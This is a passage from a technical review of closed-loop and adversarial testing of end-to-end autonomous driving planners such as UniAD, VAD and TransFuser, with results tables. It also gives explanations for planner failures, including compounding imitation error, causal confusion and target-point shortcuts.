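A recording contains images from cameras around the car and a labelled box marking the position of each road user. To change what happened, researchers give one vehicle a new path and produce the images that the cameras would have captured. One way to do this is reconstruction, which fits a three-dimensional model to the recorded images. A renderer can then show the same street from places where the car never drove, with individual vehicles moved. The other way is generation, in which an image network draws each picture from a layout of boxes and lane markings. A generator can show scenes that no camera recorded, but it can more easily draw a vehicle badly or in slightly the wrong place.

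The tests also differ in what happens after the planner's first decision. In a fully closed-loop test, the software renders a new view each time the planner moves the car. In a generated video, the car follows a fixed path whatever the planner does, so the test is open-loop even if the video looks realistic. In a two-stage test, which falls between these, the planner makes one plan from a real image and another from each of several views that the researchers rendered beforehand from positions near where the first plan might end.

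### A car on a collision course

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024), the best-known closed-loop test of this kind, takes its scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars. It reconstructs 14 drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded urban driving. It removes all moving road users from each scene, then puts one back as the target. If the target and the ego vehicle both keep their speed and steering, they collide after about 4 seconds.

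At each step, a neural renderer produces the camera images and the planner proposes a path up to 3 seconds ahead. A controller turns this path into steering and acceleration, and a bicycle model like KING's computes the car's motion. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the target's position, heading and speed.

In the stationary scenarios, the target stands in the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner can brake hard or steer around it. In the frontal scenarios, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane. Braking only makes this crash less severe, so the planner has to steer away. In the side scenarios, the target crosses from the left or right, and the planner can brake or pass ahead of it with a slight swerve.

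A run earns up to five points:

$$NNS = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - v_i / v_r\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the speed at which the two vehicles hit each other, and $v_r$ is what that speed would have been if the ego vehicle had done nothing. If the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 10 metres per second and brakes to 4 before hitting it, the score is 4 × (1 − 4/10) = 2.4. Unlike CARLA's driving score, this score depends on the impact speed.

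By default, UniAD has a correction step after the network that shifts the planned waypoints away from where the network predicts other road users will be. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD with and without this step and added a similar one to VAD. They also tested a rule that keeps a constant speed and brakes for any object detected in a corridor 4 metres wide and extending 2 seconds ahead.

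In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) later ran SparseDrive, a newer camera-based planner, through the same test before retraining it on dangerous scenes. Their figure for UniAD was 66.7%, close to the original 68.7%, so the two sets of results seem comparable. The table shows collision rates as shares of all runs.

| Driver | Frontal | Stationary | Side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
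| UniAD, network alone | 98.4% | 87.8% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 92.4% | 34.8% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD, network alone | 99.6% | 96.2% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD with correction | 73.6% | 28.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| SparseDrive | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 100.0% | 9.6% | 100.0% | 69.9% |

In the stationary scenarios, UniAD's network drove into a stationary vehicle in 87.8% of runs. The braking rule, using the same network's detections, did so in only 9.6%, so UniAD had usually detected the vehicle but did not plan around it. TransFuser++ failed in the same way on a blocked road in Fail2Drive. On the unaltered recordings of the same 14 drives, only 0.21% of UniAD's plans led to a collision within 3 seconds, so an ordinary open-loop test barely reveals the problem.

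The scores suggest that the networks often didn't slow down. UniAD's network alone averaged 0.10 points in the frontal scenarios. The 1.6% of runs without a collision account for 0.08 of that, so the network earned almost nothing for reducing the impact speed in the other runs. The braking rule crashed in every frontal run but averaged 1.80 points, which means it cut the impact speed by about 45%.

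UniAD's correction step prevents many crashes with stationary vehicles, but it moves each waypoint separately and doesn't fully account for the ego vehicle's width. Some corrections were too small, and the car clipped the other vehicle. In other runs, the step pushed waypoints to the far side of the other vehicle, so the car accelerated and steered into it.

The overall rate gives equal weight to the three types of scenario, so it can hide large differences between them. SparseDrive and the corrected VAD have similar overall rates, but SparseDrive hit stationary vehicles about twice as often and did better in side scenarios. Different behavior can also produce the same average score. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reported a frontal score of 2.38 for the planner VaVAM, which it described as the state of the art. VaVAM could have earned that score by avoiding just under half of the crashes and never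 braking in the others, or by avoiding none and cutting the impact speed by about 60%.

### Adversaries that a computer selects

Ljungbergh and colleagues designed each NeuroNCAP scenario by hand. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, automated the choice of the dangerous path and kept the test closed-loop. They used 500 segments of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and ran each one twice. In the first run, the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the planner drives, and the software records the ego vehicle's path. A prediction model trained on real traffic then proposes 32 possible paths for a nearby vehicle. In the second run, this vehicle follows the path $\tau$ with the highest score:

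$$\mathrm{Score}(\tau) = p \cdot c^{\,w_c} \cdot e^{-w_j J(\tau)}, \qquad c = \gamma^{\,t_c - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the prediction model assigns to the path, and $J$ measures how jerky the motion is. The path would first hit the recorded ego vehicle at time step $t_c$. Since $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, earlier collisions score higher. The weights $w_c$ and $w_j$ set the importance of an early collision and of smooth motion, respectively.

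For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $w_c$ is 1, a path that has a probability of 0.3 and causes a collision at step 5 scores 0.3 × 0.8⁴ = 0.12. An equally smooth path that has a probability of 0.1 and causes a collision at step 2 scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The software selects the first path because it is more plausible, even though its collision comes later. KING has no equivalent of $p$, which is one reason some of its cars drive strangely.

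Geng and colleagues generated the camera images by adapting Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, and training it on nuScenes. For each frame, the model receives the lane markings and the bounding boxes of nearby objects as they would appear in each camera, plus the previous frame to keep the weather and street consistent. The planner receives a new set of images twice per second.

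| Measure | UniAD, normal traffic | UniAD, adversarial | VAD, normal traffic | VAD, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-collision score | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Route completion | 0.905 | 0.679 | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Segments completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

The driving score here, which differs from CARLA's, multiplies route completion by the average of a moment-by-moment score covering collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. The driving score fell by 48% for UniAD and 45% for VAD. UniAD's small lead in completed segments also disappeared. With 500 segments, the remaining difference of 1 percentage point could easily be due to chance.

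In one intersection scene, UniAD began to move out of the way but still crashed, while VAD took no evasive action. Geng and colleagues do not report whether a better driver could have avoided these collisions. Their formula favours early collisions, which leave the least time to react, so some of the segments the planners failed may have been impossible to complete. But the adversary selects its path only once and doesn't adapt if the planner drives differently in the second run, which makes this attack weaker than KING's repeated search.

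*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate search but doesn't let the planner drive. A diffusion model trained on recorded human driving proposes realistic paths for a randomly selected vehicle by gradually removing noise. A simple physics simulation makes each path drivable. A scoring rule then penalises leaving the road or hitting anything, and rewards coming close to the ego vehicle. The search keeps the better paths, adds some noise to them, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and repeats this for five rounds.

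Xu and colleagues discard the scene if the best path collides with the ego vehicle's recorded path, so in every remaining scene the human driver's recorded path is a safe solution, as in AdvSim. An image generator then turns the scene into video from six cameras. Generating a scene takes nearly 14 minutes, about half of it for the images, so rendering every candidate path would have been far too slow.

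The collection has 156 scenes and 6,115 samples. For each sample, a planner proposes a 3-second path, which counts as a collision if it would hit anything. As a control, Xu and colleagues passed the original nuScenes recordings through the same image generator without adding an adversary. The collision rates below are averages over the first one, two and three seconds of each plan.

| Planner | Original recordings | Re-rendered recordings | With adversarial vehicle |
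|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The collision rate rose about twelvefold for UniAD and nineteenfold for VAD compared with the re-rendered recordings. The rates are still far below NeuroNCAP's because they are calculated over samples, about 39 per scene, and the adversarial vehicle may be a threat in only a few of them. SparseDrive, which has the lowest rate in this table, crashed in more than half of its NeuroNCAP runs.

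Xu and colleagues describe two of UniAD's errors. In one scene, a vehicle was overtaking the ego vehicle on the right. UniAD predicted that the other vehicle would turn right, so it did not yield. Xu and colleagues suggest that vehicles in the right lane usually turn right in the training data. In the other scene, a vehicle cut in from the left lane, but UniAD predicted that it would stay in its lane and did not adjust its own path. Both explanations are plausible, but Xu and colleagues did not test them by changing the training data.

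These are prediction errors, but UniAD also crashes into stationary vehicles in NeuroNCAP, where prediction isn't the problem. Xu and colleagues also found scenes in which UniAD predicted other vehicles' movements reasonably well and still planned an unsafe path. Better predictions would therefore prevent only some of the collisions.

### What real images reveal about TransFuser

TransFuser is largely absent from these tests for practical reasons. Its usual versions were trained in CARLA and would first need retraining on real recordings. They also need LiDAR data that match the altered scene. The renderer behind NeuroNCAP can produce such data, but Ljungbergh and colleagues used only its camera images because the planners they wanted to test don't use LiDAR. Xu and colleagues leave LiDAR-based planners to future work.

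One exception is *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), which includes a TransFuser model in its study of planners trained on real NAVSIM recordings. It tests such planners, without further training, on scenarios with four levels of difficulty, from easy to extreme.

The clearest published results are for Latent TransFuser, the camera-only variant, on NAVSIM v2. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents this test, which is designed to approximate closed-loop driving with less computation. In stage one, the planner produces a 4-second path from a real recorded scene, and a simulator carries out the path without giving the planner any new input. In stage two, the planner makes a new 4-second plan from each of a set of positions around the place where the human driver was after 4 seconds,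 using images that Cao and colleagues rendered in advance. The positions are up to 2 metres to either side, at half-metre intervals, and 5 metres apart along the road.

The final score is the stage-one score multiplied by a weighted average of the stage-two scores. The weight of view $i$ depends on the distance between its position $x^i$ and the point $\hat{x}$ where the first plan ended:

$$w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.1$$

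With distances in metres, a view exactly at the endpoint has a weight of 1, a view half a metre away has a weight of 0.29, and a view one metre away has a weight of 0.007. The stage-two score therefore depends almost entirely on how the planner continues from the rendered position nearest the endpoint. Cao and colleagues also removed starting positions that already involved a collision or another serious violation. The procedure does not make other drivers behave dangerously, so a good score shows that the planner can recover from a small deviation in recorded traffic, but not that it can avoid a car on a collision course.

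Nguyen and colleagues tested Latent TransFuser and LTFv6, a camera-only version of TFv6, on navhard, a difficult set of NAVSIM v2 scenes. They also used a Waymo test weighted towards rare, safety-critical situations, which scores 5-second plans based on human raters' judgements.

| Planner | NAVSIM v2, navhard | Waymo rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Small network without camera input | 12.7 | 7.31 |
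| Latent TransFuser | 23.1 | not reported |
| LTFv6 | 28.3 | 7.51 |
| LTFv6 with extra CARLA images | 31.4 | 7.76 |
| Reference driver | 51.3 (privileged planner) | 8.10 (human) |

Latent TransFuser reached less than half of the privileged planner's score, and the best LTFv6 reached about 61%. The extra CARLA images trained LTFv6 only to recognise objects and roads, so its improvement seems to come from better perception. On the Waymo test, a network with no view of the road scored 7.31, only 0.79 points below the human driver. Scores on this test are therefore a weak measure of whether a planner reacts to the danger in front of it, although the test's scenes are closer to this report's subject than NAVSIM's.

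*CausalDrive* (2026) reports a much higher TransFuser score of 76.7, but it used a different set of scenes, navtest, so the score isn't comparable with the navhard results. In navtest's normal recorded traffic, TransFuser scored 96.9 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 89.9 for staying on the drivable area.

### Could the images have caused the crashes?

A planner may fail in a rebuilt scene because a vehicle was poorly rendered, rather than because the planner made a bad decision. Ljungbergh and colleagues checked for this by running their planners on the original recordings and on rendered copies. UniAD's detection score was nearly the same on the originals (0.490) and the copies (0.489), while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The average error of UniAD's planned path after 3 seconds rose slightly, from 1.16 to 1.24 metres.

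In the altered scenes, UniAD detected the target vehicle in 83% to 98% of cases when it was 5 to 25 metres away, depending on the scenario and distance. VAD's rate fell to 64% for side scenarios at 15 to 25 metres, partly because the network covers only 15 metres to each side. The check was lenient, since a detection counted if its centre was within 2 metres of the target's. Even so, these rates and the success of the braking rule make it unlikely that poor images explain most of the crashes into stationary vehicles.

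UniAD and VAD plan from the network's internal features as well as the boxes they output, so a rendered vehicle could produce a correct box and still affect the plan through slightly wrong features. The small change in path error is evidence against a large effect, but it was measured on recordings without any near-collisions.

The evidence is weaker for Geng and colleagues' platform. UniAD's average precision in detecting objects fell from 37.93 on real images to 18.46 on the platform's generated ones, while its lane score fell only from 31.31 to 28.52. Geng and colleagues describe the gap between real and generated images as minimal for most measures of perception. That is fair for lanes but not for road users, which matter most in a collision test.

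Both traffic conditions used the same image generator, so poor images alone can't explain why the scores fell when adversaries were added. But a missed detection is often harmless when the other vehicle stays in its lane, and much less so when it cuts in. UniAD's driving score therefore fell by nearly half because of both poor planning and poor images, and the drop could overstate how badly UniAD would handle the same adversary with real cameras.

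Challenger's re-rendered recordings are a useful control. Re-rendering alone raised UniAD's collision rate only from 0.29% to 0.32%, compared with 3.95% on the adversarial videos. Vehicles looked slightly less consistent from frame to frame in the adversarial videos than in the re-rendered ones, so the control may miss a small part of the effect of image generation.

### Short scenes and traffic that doesn't react

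Ljungbergh and colleagues report visual faults in the rebuilt scenes when the ego vehicle moves far from the recording car's route or comes very close to another object. A planner that swerves therefore gets worse images than one that drives straight on, just when image quality matters most. Their renderer also cannot handle pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they move, so the rebuilt scenes provide no real-image counterpart to Fail2Drive's pedestrians in the lane.

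This also limits the length of the tests. Nguyen and colleagues argue that tests built on replayed or reconstructed recordings cannot assess driving over long distances. A few seconds are enough to find out whether a planner brakes for a stationary car, but not whether it returns to its lane afterwards, which TFv5 had trouble doing at CARLA's roadworks.

| Test | Source of images | Do the planner's actions change its view? | Other vehicles | Length |
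|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP | Reconstruction | Yes | One target on a fixed path | About 4 seconds to impact |
| Driving in Corner Case | Generation | Yes | One adversary on a preselected path | One recorded segment |
| Challenger | Generation | No | Fixed paths | 3-second plans |
| NAVSIM v2 | Real images, then reconstruction | Only between the two stages | React by a simple rule | Two 4-second plans |

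In NeuroNCAP, the oncoming driver never brakes or steers back, although a real driver probably would, so a collision is more likely than on the road. But because the oncoming vehicle follows a fixed path, a planner can also avoid it by luck, as it can in finished KING scenarios.

The effect of fixed traffic is easier to see in ordinary scenes. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreates in CARLA 800 traffic scenes recorded at 15 intersections in Beijing. All other road users repeat their recorded movements, so if the planner waits longer than the recorded driver did, the car behind may drive into it. Yu and colleagues accepted this because simulating reactions for so many road users would be slow, and existing models of reacting traffic can produce erratic behaviour at busy intersections. Without any adversary, UniAD succeeded in 47% of the test scenes and VAD in 35%, though some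 of the failures may be due to the replay instead of the planner. DriveE2E supplies LiDAR data, so it would suit TransFuser better than most tests of this type, but none of the five planners in the study belongs to the TransFuser family.

DriveE2E also shows one way recordings can make a test too easy. Its traffic data come from cameras mounted high above the intersections, which see road users that a car's own cameras would miss. When Yu and colleagues removed everyone hidden from the ego vehicle's cameras, VAD's driving score rose from 62.29 to 65.89 and UniAD's from 77.62 to 78.49. Scenes rebuilt from a single car's recording, such as those from nuScenes, may lack hidden road users like a cyclist who suddenly appears from behind a bus.

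### Crash reports from robotaxis

Crash reports from deployed robotaxis add real events that a test author might never think of. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which makes such cases easier to find and turn into new tests. But the reports can't be used to measure adversarial robustness, because they leave out dangerous encounters that ended without a crash. Ten crashes in twenty encounters with red-light runners would suggest a much less robust system than ten in two thousand. NHTSA also cautions that it does not adjust the counts for fleet size or distance driven. The crash records can't show how TransFuser would have driven either,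 because no one can repeat the same event with another planner, and the robotaxis run proprietary software with more sensors and safeguards.

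## Why imitation-trained planners fail around unfamiliar agents

Researchers can rarely tell from a crash alone why a planner failed. They have to change one part of its training data, network or input, keep the rest the same, and see whether it drives differently. Several groups have done this with TransFuser and related planners, nearly always in ordinary CARLA traffic. Their results support several overlapping explanations, the oldest of which does not involve other road users.

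### Small errors that build up

Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A planner breaks this assumption as soon as it drives, because its own steering and braking affect what it sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that small mistakes can therefore compound, and derived an upper bound on the resulting error that grows with the square of the task's length.

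Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound in a simple form. A drive lasts $T$ steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when planner $\pi$ drives, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. In the situations that the expert encounters, the planner chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$. Then

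$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One of KING's scenes has 80 steps. If the planner differs from the expert on one step in a thousand, the extra penalty can reach 80² × 0.001 = 6.4, out of a possible 80. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the limit would be 80 × 0.001 = 0.08.

The square arises because a longer drive has more chances for a mistake and more steps for that mistake to ruin. In this example, the probability of at least one mistake is about 7.7%. Suppose the first mistake takes the car somewhere the expert never went, and every step from then on has a cost of 1. Such a mistake ruins about 41 steps on average, so the expected cost is 0.077 × 41, or about 3.2. The general bound is twice as large, but quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the same figures give about 3.1 expected mistakes.

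Interactive training can reduce this growth. In DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, the planner drives and the expert labels every situation the planner gets into with the action it would have taken there. The planner then trains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. If the planner ends up differing from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

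$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can correct any mistake at a cost of 1, the bound for 80 steps is 0.08. If a correction can cost 5, the bound is 0.4.

The linear bound requires an expert to label the planner's mistakes as they happen, which is easy for a program in a simulator but hard for a human driver. Its $\epsilon$ also differs from the one in the other bound. It includes errors in the strange positions that the planner gets itself into, where copying the expert may be harder, so it could be well above 0.001. DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant and assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

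Near a dangerous car, the most important condition is that mistakes can be corrected. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ can grow in proportion to $T$, which makes the linear bound no better than the quadratic one. Suppose that braking one step late, a quarter of a second in KING's scenes, makes a crash unavoidable and ruins the remaining 40 steps. Then $u$ is 40 and the bound returns to 3.2.

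Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that recorded demonstrations alone can be enough to keep the growth in error linear. For deterministic experts, the proof requires a network that applies the same rule at every step, could in principle copy the expert exactly, and is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability. TransFuser and AIM don't meet the last two conditions, because their expert uses information that the sensors don't provide and they train on L1 distances.

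*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for continuous actions such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and the expert is smooth and deterministic. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains why this doesn't contradict the guarantee for the logarithmic loss. That guarantee requires the learned and expert policies to be close as probability distributions, which isn't feasible for continuous control even when the expert is deterministic. TransFuser++ predicts continuous path points and discrete speed classes, so neither result describes it exactly.

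This theory can't prove that compounding error caused a particular crash. An upper bound of 6.4 still allows the true value to be zero, and the problems in which errors grow fastest are ones that theorists constructed to produce that growth. A more direct test would restart the planner a few seconds before the crash, with the position and speed that the expert would have had. If the planner then avoids the other car, accumulated error probably caused the crash. NeuroNCAP comes close to this test. Each run starts from a recorded human drive about four seconds before impact, and UniAD's network still drove into stationary vehicles in most runs. Compounding error is an unlikely explanation for most of those crashes because the network had little time to drift.

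The bounds also assume that only the driver changes between training and testing. A pig in the road or a car controlled by KING changes the traffic too, so the planner's error rate could be far above 0.001 as soon as the new agent appears, even if the planner has made no earlier mistakes.

### Learning the wrong reason to brake

Recorded driving shows what the expert did, but not why. Suppose a network learns from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network can get a low training error by braking only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian ahead. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives this example and calls the failure causal misidentification. Most later papers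 call it causal confusion.

De Haan and colleagues tested this idea by training pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of simple control tasks and Atari games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, shown as a symbol on the screen in the Atari games. The networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves more accurately on held-out recordings but scored fewer points when it played.

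The same pattern appears in driving results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from another group, which trained planners in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A planner given the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it went only about half as far and had more collisions, 6.49 against 3.38. The collision figures varied a lot between runs (±5.72 and ±2.55), so they are weak evidence on their own, but the shorter distance also suggests worse driving. AIM uses only the current image because of results like these.

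CARLA planners have a well-known version of this problem, which *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) calls the inertia problem. Stationary cars in the recordings mostly stay stationary, so the network learns to link low speed with not accelerating. As a result, it stops too often and has trouble starting again. TransFuser's creep rule works around this.

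Codevilla and colleagues also describe a more general bias in driving data. Most driving is uneventful, so each additional hour of recordings mostly repeats what the data already contains. They found that adding demonstrations brought diminishing benefits and could even worsen performance in unfamiliar surroundings. None of the planners they compared dealt reliably with dense traffic.

In Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that planners reacted to emergency vehicles that ignored right of way, but often not to ordinary cars that did the same. These failures look like causal confusion in a broader sense. Researchers could test this conclusively by retraining the planner on data in which ordinary cars also ignore right of way and checking whether the failures disappear.

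De Haan and colleagues look for the true causes in a similar way. They train one network to act on many subsets of its inputs, then choose a subset either by asking the expert about situations where the resulting policies disagree or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. There are $2^n$ subsets of $n$ inputs. The method also assumes that each input has a separate meaning, which a camera pixel lacks, so applying it to TransFuser would first require a way to divide the image into meaningful parts.

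### Steering at the target point

TransFuser completed most of CARLA's longer routes, even though compounding error should have made it hard to stay on them because it learned only from recorded drives. In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues traced this success to the target points, which CARLA places in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average.

The researchers trained versions of TransFuser that received either a target point or a simple command such as "turn right". They also tried adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera, a common way to teach a planner to return to its lane. The table shows averages over three training runs, each tested three times, on 16 routes in towns not in the training data.

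| Route information | Shifted images | Driving score | Route completion | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | no | 32 | 56 | 0.86 |
| Command | yes | 35 | 54 | 0.99 |
| Target point | no | 39 | 84 | 0.00 |

The car strayed from its route almost once per kilometre when it was given only commands, but never when it was given target points. To see why, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane and found that the planned waypoints pointed towards the nearest target point. The network had learned to aim at these points because the expert always drives through them. Each one brought the car back to the centre of its lane and removed the accumulated steering error.

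The same habit is dangerous when the next target point is far away. If the point lies beyond a bend, the planner may head straight for it and cut across the oncoming lane. In one such case, TransFuser's predicted road map was quite accurate but had little influence on the path. Jaeger and colleagues suspected the step that averages all image features into one list of numbers, because it discards their positions. Replacing it with a transformer decoder, which uses attention to pick out features and keeps track of where they are, reduced collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted images reduced them to 0.10.

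The expert in this study had only four target speeds, 0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h, but TransFuser's waypoints averaged over them and could produce any speed in between. TransFuser had 0.70 collisions with vehicles per kilometre with these waypoints, slightly fewer than the 0.83 of the version that averages over speed classes. However, the waypoints didn't show whether a medium speed was the predicted speed or a compromise between stopping and driving on. They also gave no steering direction when the car was standing still, because all four waypoints then lay on the same spot.

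This kind of averaging slows the car only when the network is uncertain. If the network assigns 95% probability to 29 km/h and 5% to stopping, the average is 27.6 km/h, so the car barely slows. An unfamiliar agent can produce such misplaced confidence, as when TransFuser++ selected full speed towards a vehicle it had detected across the road. Jaeger and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed this problem because they used slow traffic and lanes without static obstacles.

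### When the expert has too much information

For years, CARLA researchers tried to improve planners by giving them better experts to copy. In *LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues argue that an expert can drive well and still produce bad training data. The expert PDM-Lite, for example, may brake for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a van. The resulting training example pairs an image of a van and an empty lane with the instruction to brake. Because the pedestrian isn't visible in the image, the planner might learn to ignore such examples, or to brake for some irrelevant feature.

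The expert's exact knowledge of other cars' speeds causes a different problem. Suppose the expert wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that is 40 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second. The turn takes 3.5 seconds and the other car needs 4 to arrive, so the expert can go with half a second to spare. A planner that copies this manoeuvre has to estimate the speed from its sensors. If it estimates 10 metres per second but the car is moving at 12, the car arrives after 3.3 seconds and hits the planner's car. The planner has learned a margin from the expert that is too small to allow for errors in its own speed estimates.

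Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the planner's camera view, which they adjusted for weather and time of day. The expert also brakes near visible hazards without relying on precise predictions, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when turning across their path. They then retrained TFv5, with its network unchanged, on a new dataset that matched the original in size and covered the same places.

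Two faults remained prominent even in clear weather and light traffic. If the target point was far away or in an odd place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planner failed to produce a coherent path. If the point was in the next lane, the planner steered aggressively towards it and ignored vehicles and other obstacles in between. Nguyen and colleagues attributed much of this to TFv5's last planning stage, a small GRU with 64 hidden units that follows a much larger transformer decoder. The target point entered at this stage, after the network had finished processing the scene, and could easily dominate the path. The target speed came from a separate output that did not use the target point, so the car could turn sharply towards the point without slowing down.

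They removed the GRU and fed the target point into the decoder together with the scene features. They then gave the planner the previous, current and next target points instead of one, and made it switch to the next point earlier. A single point only 2 or 3 metres away contains almost no information about where the route goes afterwards. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the driving score over three trainings after each change.

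| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5 with PDM-Lite's data | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| TFv5 with the new expert's data | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| GRU removed | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

The new data raised the Longest6 v2 score by 11.5 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference. This is the best evidence that the choice of demonstrations affects how safely a TransFuser model drives, because the network and the amount of data stayed the same. Better driving by the expert can't explain the gain either, since both experts score 73 on Longest6 v2. But Nguyen and colleagues made all the changes to the expert at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from ignoring hidden road users and how much from keeping larger margins.

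The other steps need similar care. Removing the GRU also changed where the target point enters the network, and either change could have helped. The gain from three target points on Longest6 v2 is only 1.4 points, which could be chance, although the 2-point gain on Bench2Drive is clear. The relative importance of the changes also depends on the test. The new data account for 59% of the total improvement on Longest6 v2 but only 24% on Bench2Drive. (TFv6's higher final scores also reflect more data, additional sensors and a larger image network.)

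Infractions per 100 kilometres generally fell with each step, but the car now left its route more often. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it no longer snaps back to the target point after getting off course. Weakening this shortcut exposed some of the compounding error that theory predicts. They also attribute most of the remaining gap between TFv6 and the expert to compounding errors and failures to recover, but they did not test this separately.

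### Planning errors with perfect object positions

AIM-BEV's collisions under KING suggested that better detection would not be enough. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) examines planning errors in more detail, using another planner without sensors. The planner receives a box and a speed for each relevant object up to 100 metres ahead, along with the route, the speed limit and a coarse road map. It learned to copy PDM-Lite from about 500,000 examples.

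On Longest6 v2, the planner scored 74.7, slightly above the expert's 73. On the long Town13 routes, which contain more difficult events, its normalised score was 28.6 against the expert's 61.55, and fell to 13.4 when the training data excluded Town13. Object detection errors can't explain this gap. Perception probably still matters, since TFv5 scored only 2.12 on the same routes after training without Town13, but the two planners differ in too many ways to say how much.

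PlanT 2.0 takes a list of objects as input, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could move or remove one object at a time and see how the plan changed. In one test, the car had to overtake an obstacle while traffic approached in the opposite lane. PlanT 2.0 planned to wait when the car pointed straight ahead. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming traffic was still there. This happened in all four scenes they tried.

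PDM-Lite pulls out only when the opposite lane is clear, so in the training data a car angled to pull out nearly always has room to pass. PlanT 2.0 learned to treat its own angle as a sign that the road was free. But the angle, like the brake light on a dashboard, results from an earlier decision and is not a reason to continue. PlanT 2.0 may therefore not abort an overtake once it has begun.

Another error came from the timing of a scripted event in which a parked car pulls out. The parked cars are arranged in a way that occurs only in this event, so PlanT 2.0 recognised it and slowed down before the parked car moved. CARLA times the pull-out by the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delayed it, and the ego vehicle got closer to the still-parked car than the expert ever had. At less than 6 metres, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive on at 36 km/h, and it hit the car as it pulled out.

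Several other failures suggest that PlanT 2.0 had memorised the expert's movements. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the car closer to an obstacle than usual, the planner didn't steer more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle. In other cases it returned to its lane too early and scraped the object it was passing. It used the same controller as the expert, so the fault lay in the planned path. The expert, PDM-Lite, passes obstacles with very little room, so a small copying error is enough to cause contact. After a collision, PlanT 2.0 often kept accelerating, because its training data contained only successful drives.

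A higher speed limit moved PlanT 2.0's planned stopping point closer to a crossing pedestrian. The model doesn't receive its own speed as an input and seems to have used the limit as a substitute, planning the longer braking distance of a faster car. In preliminary tests, giving it the actual speed made its driving worse overall, which Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute to causal confusion.

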